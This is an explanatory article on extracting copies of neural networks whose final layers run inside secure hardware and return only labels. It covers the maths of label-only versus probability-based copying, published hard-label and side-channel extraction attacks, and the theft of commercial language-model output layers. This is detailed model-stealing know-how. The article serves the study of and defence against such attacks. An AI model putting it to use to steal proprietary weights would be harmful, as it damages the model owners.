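# How closely label-only copies reproduce neural network layers shielded in secure hardware

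## Shielded layers, label-only answers and how a copy is scored

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of learned numbers, called weights, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per possible label, and the user sees the label with the highest score. In a language model, the last layer produces one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

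Many of these networks now run on phones, cameras and cars rather than on a company's servers. The usual reasons are quicker responses and data that never leaves the device, according to a review of 71 works on the security of such deployments (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). The weights are then stored on the customer's hardware. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mobile AI security, describes tools that find a model file by its suffix and others that wait until the app decrypts the model, then dump it from memory.

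A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a stronger barrier than encrypting the file. It is a walled-off part of a processor whose memory even the device's operating system cannot read. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are examples. Running the whole network inside an enclave can slow it by up to 50 times, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that enclaves on ordinary processors multiply large matrices far more slowly than a graphics chip (GPU) does, and moving data in and out of protected memory takes extra time. On the smallest devices, the network does not fit in secure memory. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that these devices have tens of kilobytes of it, while compact models need orders of magnitude more.

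Designers therefore split the network. A few layers, the shielded part, run inside the enclave, and the rest, the exposed part, run on the fast, untrusted processor. DarkneTZ, a design from 2020, is the simplest example. In the configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested, only the final classification layer sits in the enclave. The GPU runs every earlier layer and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the enclave, which computes the class scores and returns the label of the highest-scoring class.

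Splitting now competes with systems that protect the whole model. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs an entire language model under TrustZone by letting the enclave and the ordinary system take turns on the phone's AI accelerator. Huang and colleagues report that this adds 5.2 to 28.3% to the wait before the first token and slows the generation that follows by 1.3 to 4.9%. In data centres, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput losses of only 4 to 8% on Nvidia H100 chips with built-in protection. The speed argument for splitting therefore applies mostly to devices whose accelerator cannot be brought into the secure environment.

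### What the device owner can read

These designs assume a hostile owner. *TensorShield* (2025), a later splitting scheme, assumes that the attacker controls everything on the device except the enclave. If only the last layers are inside, the attacker can read the weights of every exposed layer, the activations at the boundary for any input they try, and the final label. Under this assumption, they could also feed the enclave made-up activations that no real photograph would produce. They cannot read the shielded weights or the scores from which the enclave picks its label. Zhang and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as power use.

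Designers rely heavily on the network releasing only labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who can read the whole network under attack (the victim) barely needs to query it, whereas training a replacement (the copy) on its labels alone usually takes tens of thousands of queries and gives a worse result. The stated aim of a split is to force the attacker from the first situation into the second. The benchmark for a split is the black-box baseline, which is the result of copying a victim that sits wholly inside the enclave and returns only labels. *TensorShield* treats that baseline as the best protection a split can offer.

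The label-only assumption is realistic enough, and Zhang and colleagues support it with a survey of phone apps, but it depends on which layers are shielded. Anyone who can run the last layer can read its scores, so a design that shields only early layers exposes the probabilities unless it also moves the output step into the secure hardware. The baseline also has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues say they do not try to stop information from leaking through the labels.

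### What a label leaves out

Training one model to match the outputs of another is called distillation. The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), whose paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* aimed to compress a large network, or a group of them, into a small one that needs less computation to run. Distillation also works without the consent of the large network's owner, because a copier only has to gather inputs, send them to the victim network and train the copy on the outputs.

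Suppose the copy produces scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Write $q$ for the victim's probabilities on the same input. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The second form follows from the first because the $q_k$ add up to one. Differentiating it gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the copy's scores:

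$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

Training moves each score against its slope, so a class's score rises when the copy's probability for that class is too low and falls when it is too high. The scores stop changing when $p = q$. If the victim returns only a label $y$, the copier usually replaces $q$ with the one-hot vector $e_y$, which has a 1 for class $y$ and 0 everywhere else. The loss then simplifies to $-\log p_y$, and the slope becomes $p - e_y$.

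Suppose the victim gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for dog, 0.40 for wolf and 0.05 for boat. The table shows the slopes for a copy that starts at one third for each class and for a copy that already matches the victim exactly. A negative slope means that training raises the score.

| Class | Victim | Untrained copy, soft output | Untrained copy, label | Perfect copy, soft output | Perfect copy, label |
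|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.55 | −0.22 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Wolf | 0.40 | −0.07 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Boat | 0.05 | +0.28 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.05 |

Training on the soft output (the full set of probabilities) slightly raises the untrained copy's score for wolf and greatly lowers its score for boat. Training on the label lowers both scores equally. The label is even worse for the perfect copy, which the soft output would leave unchanged. It moves that copy away from the victim's probabilities, and most of the decrease in scores falls on wolf, the class the victim nearly chose.

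Probabilities determine the exact gaps between the victim's scores. Its dog score exceeds its wolf score by $\ln(0.55/0.40) \approx 0.32$ and its boat score by $\ln(0.55/0.05) \approx 2.40$. A copier that sees only the label learns only that both gaps are positive. A victim with probabilities of 0.98 for dog and 0.01 each for wolf and boat would have returned the same label.

Repeating a query gives the copier no new information, because the enclave always returns the top class for a given input. If the victim instead drew its label at random in proportion to $q$, the copier could recover $q$ by averaging the one-hot vectors over many repeats. The copier can still query other inputs to find where the label changes from "dog" to "wolf". Each label reveals little, but with a great many of them the copier can trace the borders between classes.

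Hinton and colleagues studied the information carried by the small probabilities a network gives to wrong answers. In their example, a good network rarely mistakes a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far more rarely for a carrot. On a test set of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors, and a large, carefully regularised one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft outputs, it made 74. This is encouraging for copiers who can see probabilities, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much they would lose by seeing only labels, because the ordinary training used the true labels rather than the large network's.

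In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias against that class. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network gave to 3 on pictures of other digits. A label-only victim would have returned "3" for one of those pictures only if it misread the digit.

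The experiments used a temperature, a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax. A large $T$ flattens the probabilities, which brings out differences among very unlikely classes. A copier who receives probabilities can apply a temperature afterwards by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. This does not change a one-hot vector, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to that power.

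### Three ways to score a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines several senses in which a copy can be good, and most later work follows its definitions. Here, $O(x)$ is the victim's output on input $x$, and $\hat{O}(x)$ is the copy's.

Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the true answer, $\Pr[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y]$, over inputs and true labels $(x, y)$ drawn from the task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy and victim give the same label, whether or not that label is correct, $\Pr[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)]$, over some chosen distribution of inputs. Functional equivalence is the strictest measure and requires $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$ for every possible input.

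Even a functionally equivalent copy may have different weights from the victim. For example, doubling the weights going into a neuron of the common ReLU type and halving those coming out changes no output. When the victim returns only labels, even more about the network is left undetermined. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying all scores by the same positive number preserves every label, as does adding the same amount to each. Doubling the scores in the dog example changes the confidences from 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 to roughly 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. No number of labels could distinguish the two victims, so a label-only copier can try to reproduce the victim's decisions but not its confidence.

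Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse because a good copy of a good victim tends to score well on both, but neither determines the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test inputs, the victim labels 900 correctly and the copy labels 880 correctly. If their mistakes never fall on the same input, they disagree on 220 inputs (100 + 120) and agree on 780. If the copy instead repeats all 100 of the victim's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, and adds 20 of its own, they agree on 980. Fidelity can therefore range from 78% to 98% with the same two accuracy figures. If the mistakes were statistically independent, the expected agreement would be about 792 to 804 inputs, depending on how often the two give the same wrong label when both are wrong.

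Which score matters depends on the copier's goal. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy and would gladly correct the victim model's errors, even though each correction lowers fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with reconnaissance, where someone studies the copy to attack the victim model, for instance to find slightly altered images that fool it. That attacker needs the copy to make the same errors as the victim model. High average agreement can also mislead the attacker. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), copies of a pneumonia classifier agreed strongly with the victim model overall, yet slight random variations of such a copy still gave conflicting answers on many individual scans.

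### What the copier starts with

In a split design, a copier has the exposed weights as well as the labels, and can put those weights straight into the copy. ResNet18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, and with ten classes its final layer accounts for 5,130 of them. If the hardware shields only that layer, the copier has very little left to learn.

A copier may also have task data, meaning inputs of the kind the victim was built for. Someone with a large labelled set of the right pictures can train a decent classifier without querying the victim, so a copy's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a model trained on the same data alone. The query budget also matters. Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker fewer queries than 1% of the number of examples in the victim's training set, which is fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000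 training images. A copier who owns the device may well be able to send far more. A second survey also called *SoK* (2026), on attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, therefore recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and avoids ranking methods across papers that changed several conditions at once.

That caution applies to two comparisons. The first compares labels with soft outputs, holding the exposed weights, data and queries fixed, to measure how much protection comes from withholding probabilities. The second compares a partly shielded victim with a wholly shielded one, both returning only labels, to measure how much the exposed layers help the copier. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues makes the second comparison. In Jagielski and colleagues' large image experiments, the copier received probabilities from a victim with no exposed layers. Those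 experiments therefore differ from Zhang's in both output and shielding, and either could explain a difference in the results.

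## What labels reveal about a shielded final linear layer

Simple algebra gives the cost of seeing only labels when the enclave holds nothing but the head, the final linear layer that turns features into one score per class. The exposed layers run in the open, so the copier can read the $d$ numbers that enter the enclave. Call that list of features $h$. For each of the $K$ classes, the head has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and it computes the score

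$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The copier knows $h$ for every input they try, and wants the weights and biases.

### Probabilities turn the head into linear equations

All the softmax probabilities for an input share one denominator, which cancels when the copier divides one probability by another. Taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j).$$

The copier knows the left-hand side and $h$, so each answer gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns: the $d$ entries of $w_i - w_j$ and the number $b_i - b_j$. The copier can solve for all of them with $d+1$ answers, provided that no feature vector, with a 1 appended for the bias, is a weighted sum of the others. The same $d+1$ answers work for every pair of classes because each answer contains all $K$ probabilities.

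ResNet18's head takes $d = 512$ features, so with $K = 100$ classes it contains 100 × 513 = 51,300 numbers. The copier needs 513 answers, each of which supplies 99 independent equations, one for every class except a reference class. Together they give 50,787 equations for the 50,787 differences between the other classes' weights and biases and those of the reference class. The remaining 513 numbers are a weight vector and a bias common to all classes. They cancel in the softmax, so no output depends on them and the copier can set them to zero.

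All this assumes that the enclave returns exact probabilities. If it rounded them to two decimal places, most of the 100 classes would show as zero on most inputs, and the copier would need more answers to get an approximate result.

### Labels fix the borders between classes

If the enclave returns only the label $i$, the copier learns that

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

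With 100 classes, that is 99 inequalities in place of 99 equations. None of them compares two losing classes.

Suppose the copier had unlimited labels and so knew exactly which features lead to which class. Each class occupies a region with flat boundaries, and the boundary between neighbouring classes $i$ and $j$ lies in the plane where their scores tie. The plane determines its equation only up to a factor, just as $x + 2y = 3$ and $2x + 4y = 6$ describe the same line. The copier also knows which side of the plane belongs to class $i$, so the factor must be positive. Labels therefore determine $w_i - w_j$ and $b_i - b_j$ up to one shared positive factor for each pair of neighbouring classes.

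These factors are not independent, because the differences have to add up:

$$(w_i - w_j) + (w_j - w_k) = w_i - w_k.$$

The three differences form a triangle. The directions of a triangle's sides determine its shape but not its size, so wherever three regions meet and their borders are not parallel, the copier can work out the ratios between the three factors. Neighbouring triangles share a side, which fixes their relative sizes, so in the generic case only one unknown factor remains for the whole head.

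An example with one feature shows how the argument can fail. Let class A win when $h$ is below 0, class B between 0 and 1, and class C above 1. The scores $0$, $sh$ and $sh + t(h-1)$, respectively, produce exactly these labels for any positive $s$ and $t$, so the copier cannot tell whether $t$ equals $s$ or is a hundred times larger. The two borders here are parallel, so they never meet, which would be very unlikely with 512 features.

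Lowd and Meek showed the two-class version of this result in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), a study of how spammers might probe a filter. They found that labels are enough to reconstruct a linear classifier. Jagielski and colleagues list that attack as functionally equivalent recovery, which is accurate if only the labels matter, but not if the copy must also reproduce the victim model's scores.

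### Confidence and unused classes stay hidden

The remaining factor, $c$, scales all the scores equally, so it can't be recovered from labels. A copy with the wrong $c$ is overconfident or underconfident on every input.

For label-only attacks, Chen, Dong and colleagues count a copy as equivalent if its raw output is always $c$ times the victim's, for some fixed positive $c$ (*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*). This definition is reasonable for an attacker who wants the victim's decisions, but less so for one who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the second attack works better on a copy that closely reproduces the victim's confidence.

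The protection is thin, because only one number is missing. Suppose the copier has the head up to $c$ and computes, for some input, the margin $m_j$ by which the winning class beats each other class $j$. The victim's confidence in its answer is then

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-c\,m_j}},$$

which rises steadily with $c$. A single true value of $p_{\text{top}}$ therefore fixes $c$, and with it the confidence for every other input. An app that returned labels everywhere but printed "dog, 55%" on one screen would have given the scale away. A copier with labelled pictures of their own can also choose the $c$ that makes the copy right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. That gives sensible confidences, but they match the victim's only if the victim is itself well calibrated.

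Labels also reveal little about a class that never wins. If no input the copier can try produces features on which class $k$ has the top score, the labels show only that the class's score is always too low. Subtracting another 10 from its bias would change none of them. Some classes cannot win on any features. In a head without biases, if $w_k$ is a weighted average of other classes' weight vectors, the score of class $k$ is the same weighted average of their scores, so it never exceeds the largest of them. With soft outputs, the same 513 answers determine the weights of an unused class as exactly as those of any other.

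Neither gap lowers fidelity, so a copier who wants the victim's decisions on the inputs the device actually receives can ignore both.

### From 513 answers to a million

How many labels does the copier need if they are content to match most of the victim's decisions? Suppose they collect labels for $m$ randomly drawn inputs and keep any head that reproduces all of them. A bad head, one that disagrees with the victim on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, passes all $m$ tests with probability at most

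$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

If there are $N$ meaningfully different heads, the expected number of bad ones that match all $m$ labels is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$, which becomes small once $m$ exceeds $(\ln N)/\varepsilon$. Since $\ln N$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, $dK$, the copier needs on the order of $dK/\varepsilon$ labels.

For $d = 512$, $K = 100$ and 5% disagreement, that comes to 51,200 / 0.05, or about a million labels. This is about 2,000 times the 513 soft outputs that were enough to recover the differences exactly, whereas the labels give only 95% agreement. The bound omits constants and logarithms that could change the figure considerably, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

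Choosing the inputs helps most when the copier wants high precision. If two feature vectors have different labels, repeatedly halving the gap between them locates the border, and 20 halvings place it to within about a millionth of the original distance. Each border point supplies one equation. Ignoring scale, the head has 50,786 unknowns, so solving for it takes 50,786 border points, spread over enough pairs of classes. At 20 labels per point, that is about 1.02 million labels, much the same number as before, but the copied head is now nearly exact. Ten times the precision takes only three or four more labels per point, whereas cutting the disagreement tenfold with random inputs takes ten times as many labels.

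Recovering the layer also takes a minimum number of labels, however the inputs are chosen. One label out of 100 carries at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information. Determining 50,786 independent numbers to 10 bits each takes 507,860 bits, so it requires at least 76,000 labels. A soft output is much more efficient because it gives 99 numbers at a time.

### Why real inputs need far fewer

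The million-label figure is for the worst case, in which features can fall anywhere, including right beside the borders. In a trained classifier, most features don't fall near the borders, because training pushes the features of different classes apart so that a linear head can separate them. A copy with imprecise borders can therefore still agree with the victim.

When a border through the origin separates two classes and the features point in all directions equally often, a copied border tilted by 9 degrees disagrees with the original on 9/180, or 5%, of inputs. If no feature vector lies within 9 degrees of the true border, the same copy never disagrees. A gap around the border also limits the number of mistakes made in learning it. A classical result covers the perceptron, a simple rule that adjusts a linear classifier after each mistake. If every feature vector has length at most $R$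 and lies at least $\gamma$ from the border, the rule makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes in total. When $\gamma$ is a tenth of $R$, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of features.

In the extreme case with many classes, each class's features form a tight cluster around one centre $\mu_k$. Assigning an input to the nearest centre is equivalent to using a linear head with $w_k = \mu_k$ and $b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$, so a copier who has seen one labelled example from each cluster has a good copy. If all 100 classes are equally common, the copier needs about 519 random inputs on average to see every class. That is almost the same as the 513 soft outputs, but the copier learns much less about the layer. The copy's borders can be badly wrong in the empty space between clusters, where an unusual or deliberately altered photograph may land.

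Jagielski and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Natural inputs are a small part of all possible inputs, so fidelity on them is much easier to achieve than agreement on every input.

A good starting point further reduces the number of queries needed. The copier already has the exposed layers, which the victim's owner trained to produce features that suit the shielded head. They may also have a head of their own, trained on a few labelled pictures or taken from the public model that the owner adapted. If that head agrees with the victim on 90% of inputs, the copier needs to learn only a correction. In the counting argument above, they can rule out most of the $N$ candidates before sending any queries. Zhang and colleagues allow fewer than 500 queries, which is far below a million but still gives about 50 labels per class for a ten-class head. Their attacks on real classifiers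 with a shielded last layer are a better guide than the worst-case bound to what that many queries can achieve.

### Language-model heads

The head of a language model works in the same way, with tokens in place of classes, but it is far larger. In the smallest Llama 2 model, it has 131 million weights (4,096 features times 32,000 tokens) and no biases. Full probabilities for 4,096 inputs in general position would determine every difference between the tokens' weights. The worst-case bound for 5% disagreement is 2.6 billion labels. A copier can collect labels quickly because each generated token is one, but many tokens are rarely or never the top choice in ordinary text.

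The best-known thefts of language-model heads relied on scores. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked commercial models whose features were also hidden. Such a model computes tens of thousands of scores from only a few thousand features, so all its score vectors lie in a subspace whose dimension $d$ is the number of features. Once the attacker has collected more than $d$ score vectors, further ones add no new direction, which reveals $d$. The subspace also reveals the weight matrix $W$ up to an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, because $Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$ for any feature vector $h$. For under $20, the researchers recovered the heads of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to such a matrix. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same property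 to estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 features.

Unlike a user of those services, the owner of a split device can read $h$, which removes the ambiguity about $G$. But if the enclave returns only the top token, the owner cannot collect score vectors, so the subspace argument does not apply.

Sampled tokens fall in between, because the copier can estimate probabilities by repeating an input and counting the results. This takes far more draws for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. Estimating a probability of 0.40 to within about 0.01 takes some 2,400 draws, while a token with a probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million draws. If the copier doesn't know the sampling temperature, it again can't determine the scale.

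Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that top tokens alone can also leak exact scores if the interface lets users add a chosen bonus to a token's score, as some commercial services do. The smallest bonus that makes a token the top choice equals the gap between its score and the original top score. The bonus is in the same units as the scores, so it restores the missing scale. An enclave for a split model doesn't need this control, and its designer should leave it out.

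### When the enclave holds several layers

With more than one layer in the enclave, the borders between classes are no longer flat. A ReLU neuron passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is a single linear function and the border between two classes is flat. The border bends where a neuron switches, and the position and angle of the bend depend on that neuron's weights. Labels reveal the shape of the borders, and therefore information about the hidden layers.

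No method can exploit this with few queries for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks require a number of queries that grows exponentially with their width, even if the copier sees raw scores. For inputs with 256 possible values per pixel, a network of width 30 can require about $256^{10}$ (roughly $10^{24}$) queries, because its output is zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Any claim of efficient recovery therefore depends on trained networks being easier to copy than these.

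For years, researchers who recovered networks from raw scores described label-only answers as a defence. In 2024, Chen and colleagues broke that defence in principle for networks that choose between two classes. The number of steps in their attack grows as $n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}$ for $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and more than $10^{34}$ for ten.

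In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues reduced the attack's running time from exponential to polynomial, so it grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each new one. They work through the network one layer at a time. They use bends that belong to the same neuron to find its weights up to a scaling factor, then use a statistical test to decide which side of the bend is active. On an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, they usually recovered the hidden weights to 18 or more bits of precision.

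The researchers demonstrated parts of the attack, not a complete theft. When attacking each layer, they assumed that they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They computed the direction of the borders from the victim's weights, whereas a real copier would have to work from labels. They also left out the running time of the step that groups bends by neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that this grouping makes the runtime huge in practice.

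The attack also does not recover the head, which has no ReLUs and therefore no bends. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) gives a method for extracting the head that is also polynomial in time and queries. It builds equations from points on the borders, much like the count above. These equations do not always determine every parameter, so the method sets some of them arbitrarily and still obtains a copy that gives the same labels. Some arbitrary choices are unavoidable because labels do not determine the scale or the shared weights.

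### The objection from depth

A neuron that never switches between active and inactive leaves no bend to find. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this undermines the polynomial claim for deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, fed them random inputs, and recorded how often each neuron was active. The lowest probabilities of a neuron in a layer being active or inactive shrank exponentially with depth. They also searched for a million bends and found that each neuron's share of them was proportional to how often it switched. The copier would therefore need exponentially many queries to find the neurons that switch least often.

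Neurons that are always off don't affect the attack, because they contribute nothing to the output. But missing even one that is always on causes errors in recovering the next layer, which can make the rest of the attack fail.

The same paper partly answers this objection. An always-on ReLU passes its input along unchanged, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the copier can recover the combination there. The copy matches the victim as long as the neurons that rarely switch stay in their usual state, which they almost always do. The objection is therefore strong against exact recovery but weaker against fidelity. The copier can't fully determine a neuron that never switches, just as it can't fully determine a class that never wins, but the missing details affect almost none of the labels.

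In 2026 the same three researchers carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random test inputs, which looked like noise rather than digits or clothes. The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters, and copying each one took 5.3 billion queries, or nearly 400,000 per parameter. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take two months. Copying each six-layer network took about 106 billion queries, or more than three years at the same rate.

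### What a side channel adds

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) reduced the work of extraction by using electromagnetic signals as well as labels. They held a probe near a microcontroller and used the signal to tell whether a given neuron was on or off. The attacker can then work on each hidden layer separately, without inferring from the final label where its neurons switch on or off. The table compares their results with two of the label-only results.

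| Source | Victim | Attacker observes | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | 4 hidden layers of 16, digits | Labels | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | 6 hidden layers of 16, digits | Labels | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Coqueret and colleagues | 2,059 parameters | Labels and side channel | 142,000 | 99.5% |
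| Coqueret and colleagues | 935,370 parameters | Labels and side channel | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Coqueret and colleagues | 1.7 million parameters | Labels and side channel | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Coqueret and colleagues | Shortened MobileNet, 5,234 parameters | Labels and side channel | 397,000 | 88.4% |

The side-channel figures assume that every reading is correct. In the laboratory, a single reading was right 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 13 readings would raise that to 99.9%, so a real attack would need roughly 13 times as many readings. Numerical precision also matters. The first two networks attacked through the side channel used 64-bit numbers, while the last two used 32-bit numbers, which let small errors build up from layer to layer. The usual threat model for split designs excludes side channels, so these results provide little evidence about whether labels alone would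 reveal several shielded layers.

Labels reveal more about the final linear layer than about the layers before it. The final layer has no switching neurons for a side channel to detect, so Coqueret and colleagues trained their copy of it on the victim's labels, using random inputs left over from the earlier steps rather than real photographs. When they put the victim's true final layer on top of the copied hidden layers of the shortened MobileNet, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%. Nearly all of the disagreement had therefore come from the layer learned from labels.

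A control experiment shows how much the other layers contributed. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on the labels of a balanced set of those random inputs, agreed with the victim on only 21.1% of real test images. When the copy already had the victim's hidden layers, labels on random inputs were enough for 88.4% agreement.

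## Why copies trained on full probabilities still disagree with the original

A copy trained on full probabilities rarely matches the original on every input, even when both networks have the same design. The fair benchmark for a label-only copy is therefore the fidelity that training on full probabilities would have given, which is often well below 100%.

### The ResNet-56 experiment

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) started with an easy case in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They trained LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, to about 85% accuracy on 200 handwritten digits. They then trained a second LeNet-5 to match the original's probabilities on 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the copy agreed with the original on over 99% of test digits.

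Their harder case was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. The copy again had the same design as the victim and learned only from the victim's probabilities, not from the true labels. No more photographs from the same source were publicly available, so the researchers added synthetic images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100.

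Adding synthetic images raised the copy's fidelity on test images, but fidelity stayed below 80% and task accuracy fell. The copy trained only on the original photographs was more accurate than the victim. It lost that advantage as its fidelity rose, because a perfect copy would have exactly the victim's accuracy. When the victim was instead a group of three networks with averaged probabilities, which is more accurate than a single network, the copy's accuracy rose slightly along with its fidelity.

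### Capacity, data and optimization

The copy's size can't explain the disagreement, since the victim's own weights would fit into the copy exactly. Stanton and colleagues also tried deeper copies of groups of networks, which raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The problem occurred across designs and datasets. Agreement stayed below 85% for VGG networks, an older design. It was 85.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and 86.5% for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

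Another possibility is that the copier has too few images, or the wrong ones, so a copy can match the victim on all of them and still differ elsewhere. To test this, the researchers copied a group of five networks while varying the training images with rotations, colour changes, blends of two photographs and other alterations. The best method, blending, reached 86% agreement. Ordinary flips and crops reached 84.5% when combined with a temperature of 4, so the extra variety added little.

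Another experiment used CIFAR-100 split in half. The original models were trained on one half, and the copies were trained on the same half, the other half or both. Copies trained on the other half agreed with the originals more often than copies trained on the same half, but were less accurate. The best agreement was again around 85%.

The remaining explanation was optimization, the search for weights that minimise the loss. If the search fails, the copy disagrees with the victim even on the images used to train the copy, as it did here. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the ResNet-56 copy matched the victim on only 95% of its training images. With a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, it matched on about 60%. Yet that combination gave better agreement on test images than some methods that fitted their training images more closely. More varied images give the copier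 more information about the victim but make the search harder.

The researchers then tried a simpler case, copying a ResNet-20 into another ResNet-20. The two networks agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs, or passes through those images, and on 83% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement.

What did work was starting close to the answer. The researchers mixed the victim's final weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$,

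$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r,$$

and trained the copy from there. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, the copy reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images. The loss has many separate valleys, and training goes to the bottom of whichever one it starts in. The victim's weights lie at the bottom of one valley, but a random start usually leads to another.

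### Random starts and training order

Two ordinary training runs on the same data also produce different models, partly because the initial weights are random. Training then updates the weights slightly after each small batch of images, so the order of the batches affects the result. Graphics chips add a third source of variation, because they sum many numbers in parallel and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

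Jagielski and colleagues measured these effects on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images on which their networks were about 90% accurate. The copier had the victim's training images and exact training settings. The researchers repeated each setup ten times and measured agreement on three kinds of input.

| Inputs | Same start and order | Same order only | Same start only | Both different |
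|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the victim | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing both the initial weights and the batch order raised agreement by only 0.3 points on test images, but by about 6 points on altered images and noise, where agreement was much lower to begin with. Knowing just one of the two did not help. Stanton and colleagues also found no benefit from knowing the initial weights. Their ResNet-20 copies agreed with the victim on 77.1% of test images when they shared its initial weights and 77.2% when they did not. Knowing the victim's final weights helps a copier far more than knowing its initial weights.

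Copies can exceed the limit of about 93.4% fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues concluded would hold even for a copier with the exact training set. In the same paper, a copy of a victim trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reached 97.6%. That victim was 97.4% accurate, and easier tasks leave fewer doubtful inputs for the two models to disagree on.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues report a similar figure for a different dataset in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*. They gave ActiveThief, a leading copying method, the victim's architecture, initial weights, CIFAR training images and optimizer settings. The resulting copy reached 94.25% fidelity, so it still disagreed with the victim on about one test image in 17.

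They argue that the limit comes from using training methods designed to learn a task, when the goal is to reproduce a particular network. They instead use some queries to estimate the victim's weights, start the copy from those estimates, make each of its layers five times wider, and finish with extra training on all the collected answers. A wider copy has more neurons, so each of the victim's neurons is more likely to have one in the copy that starts near it.

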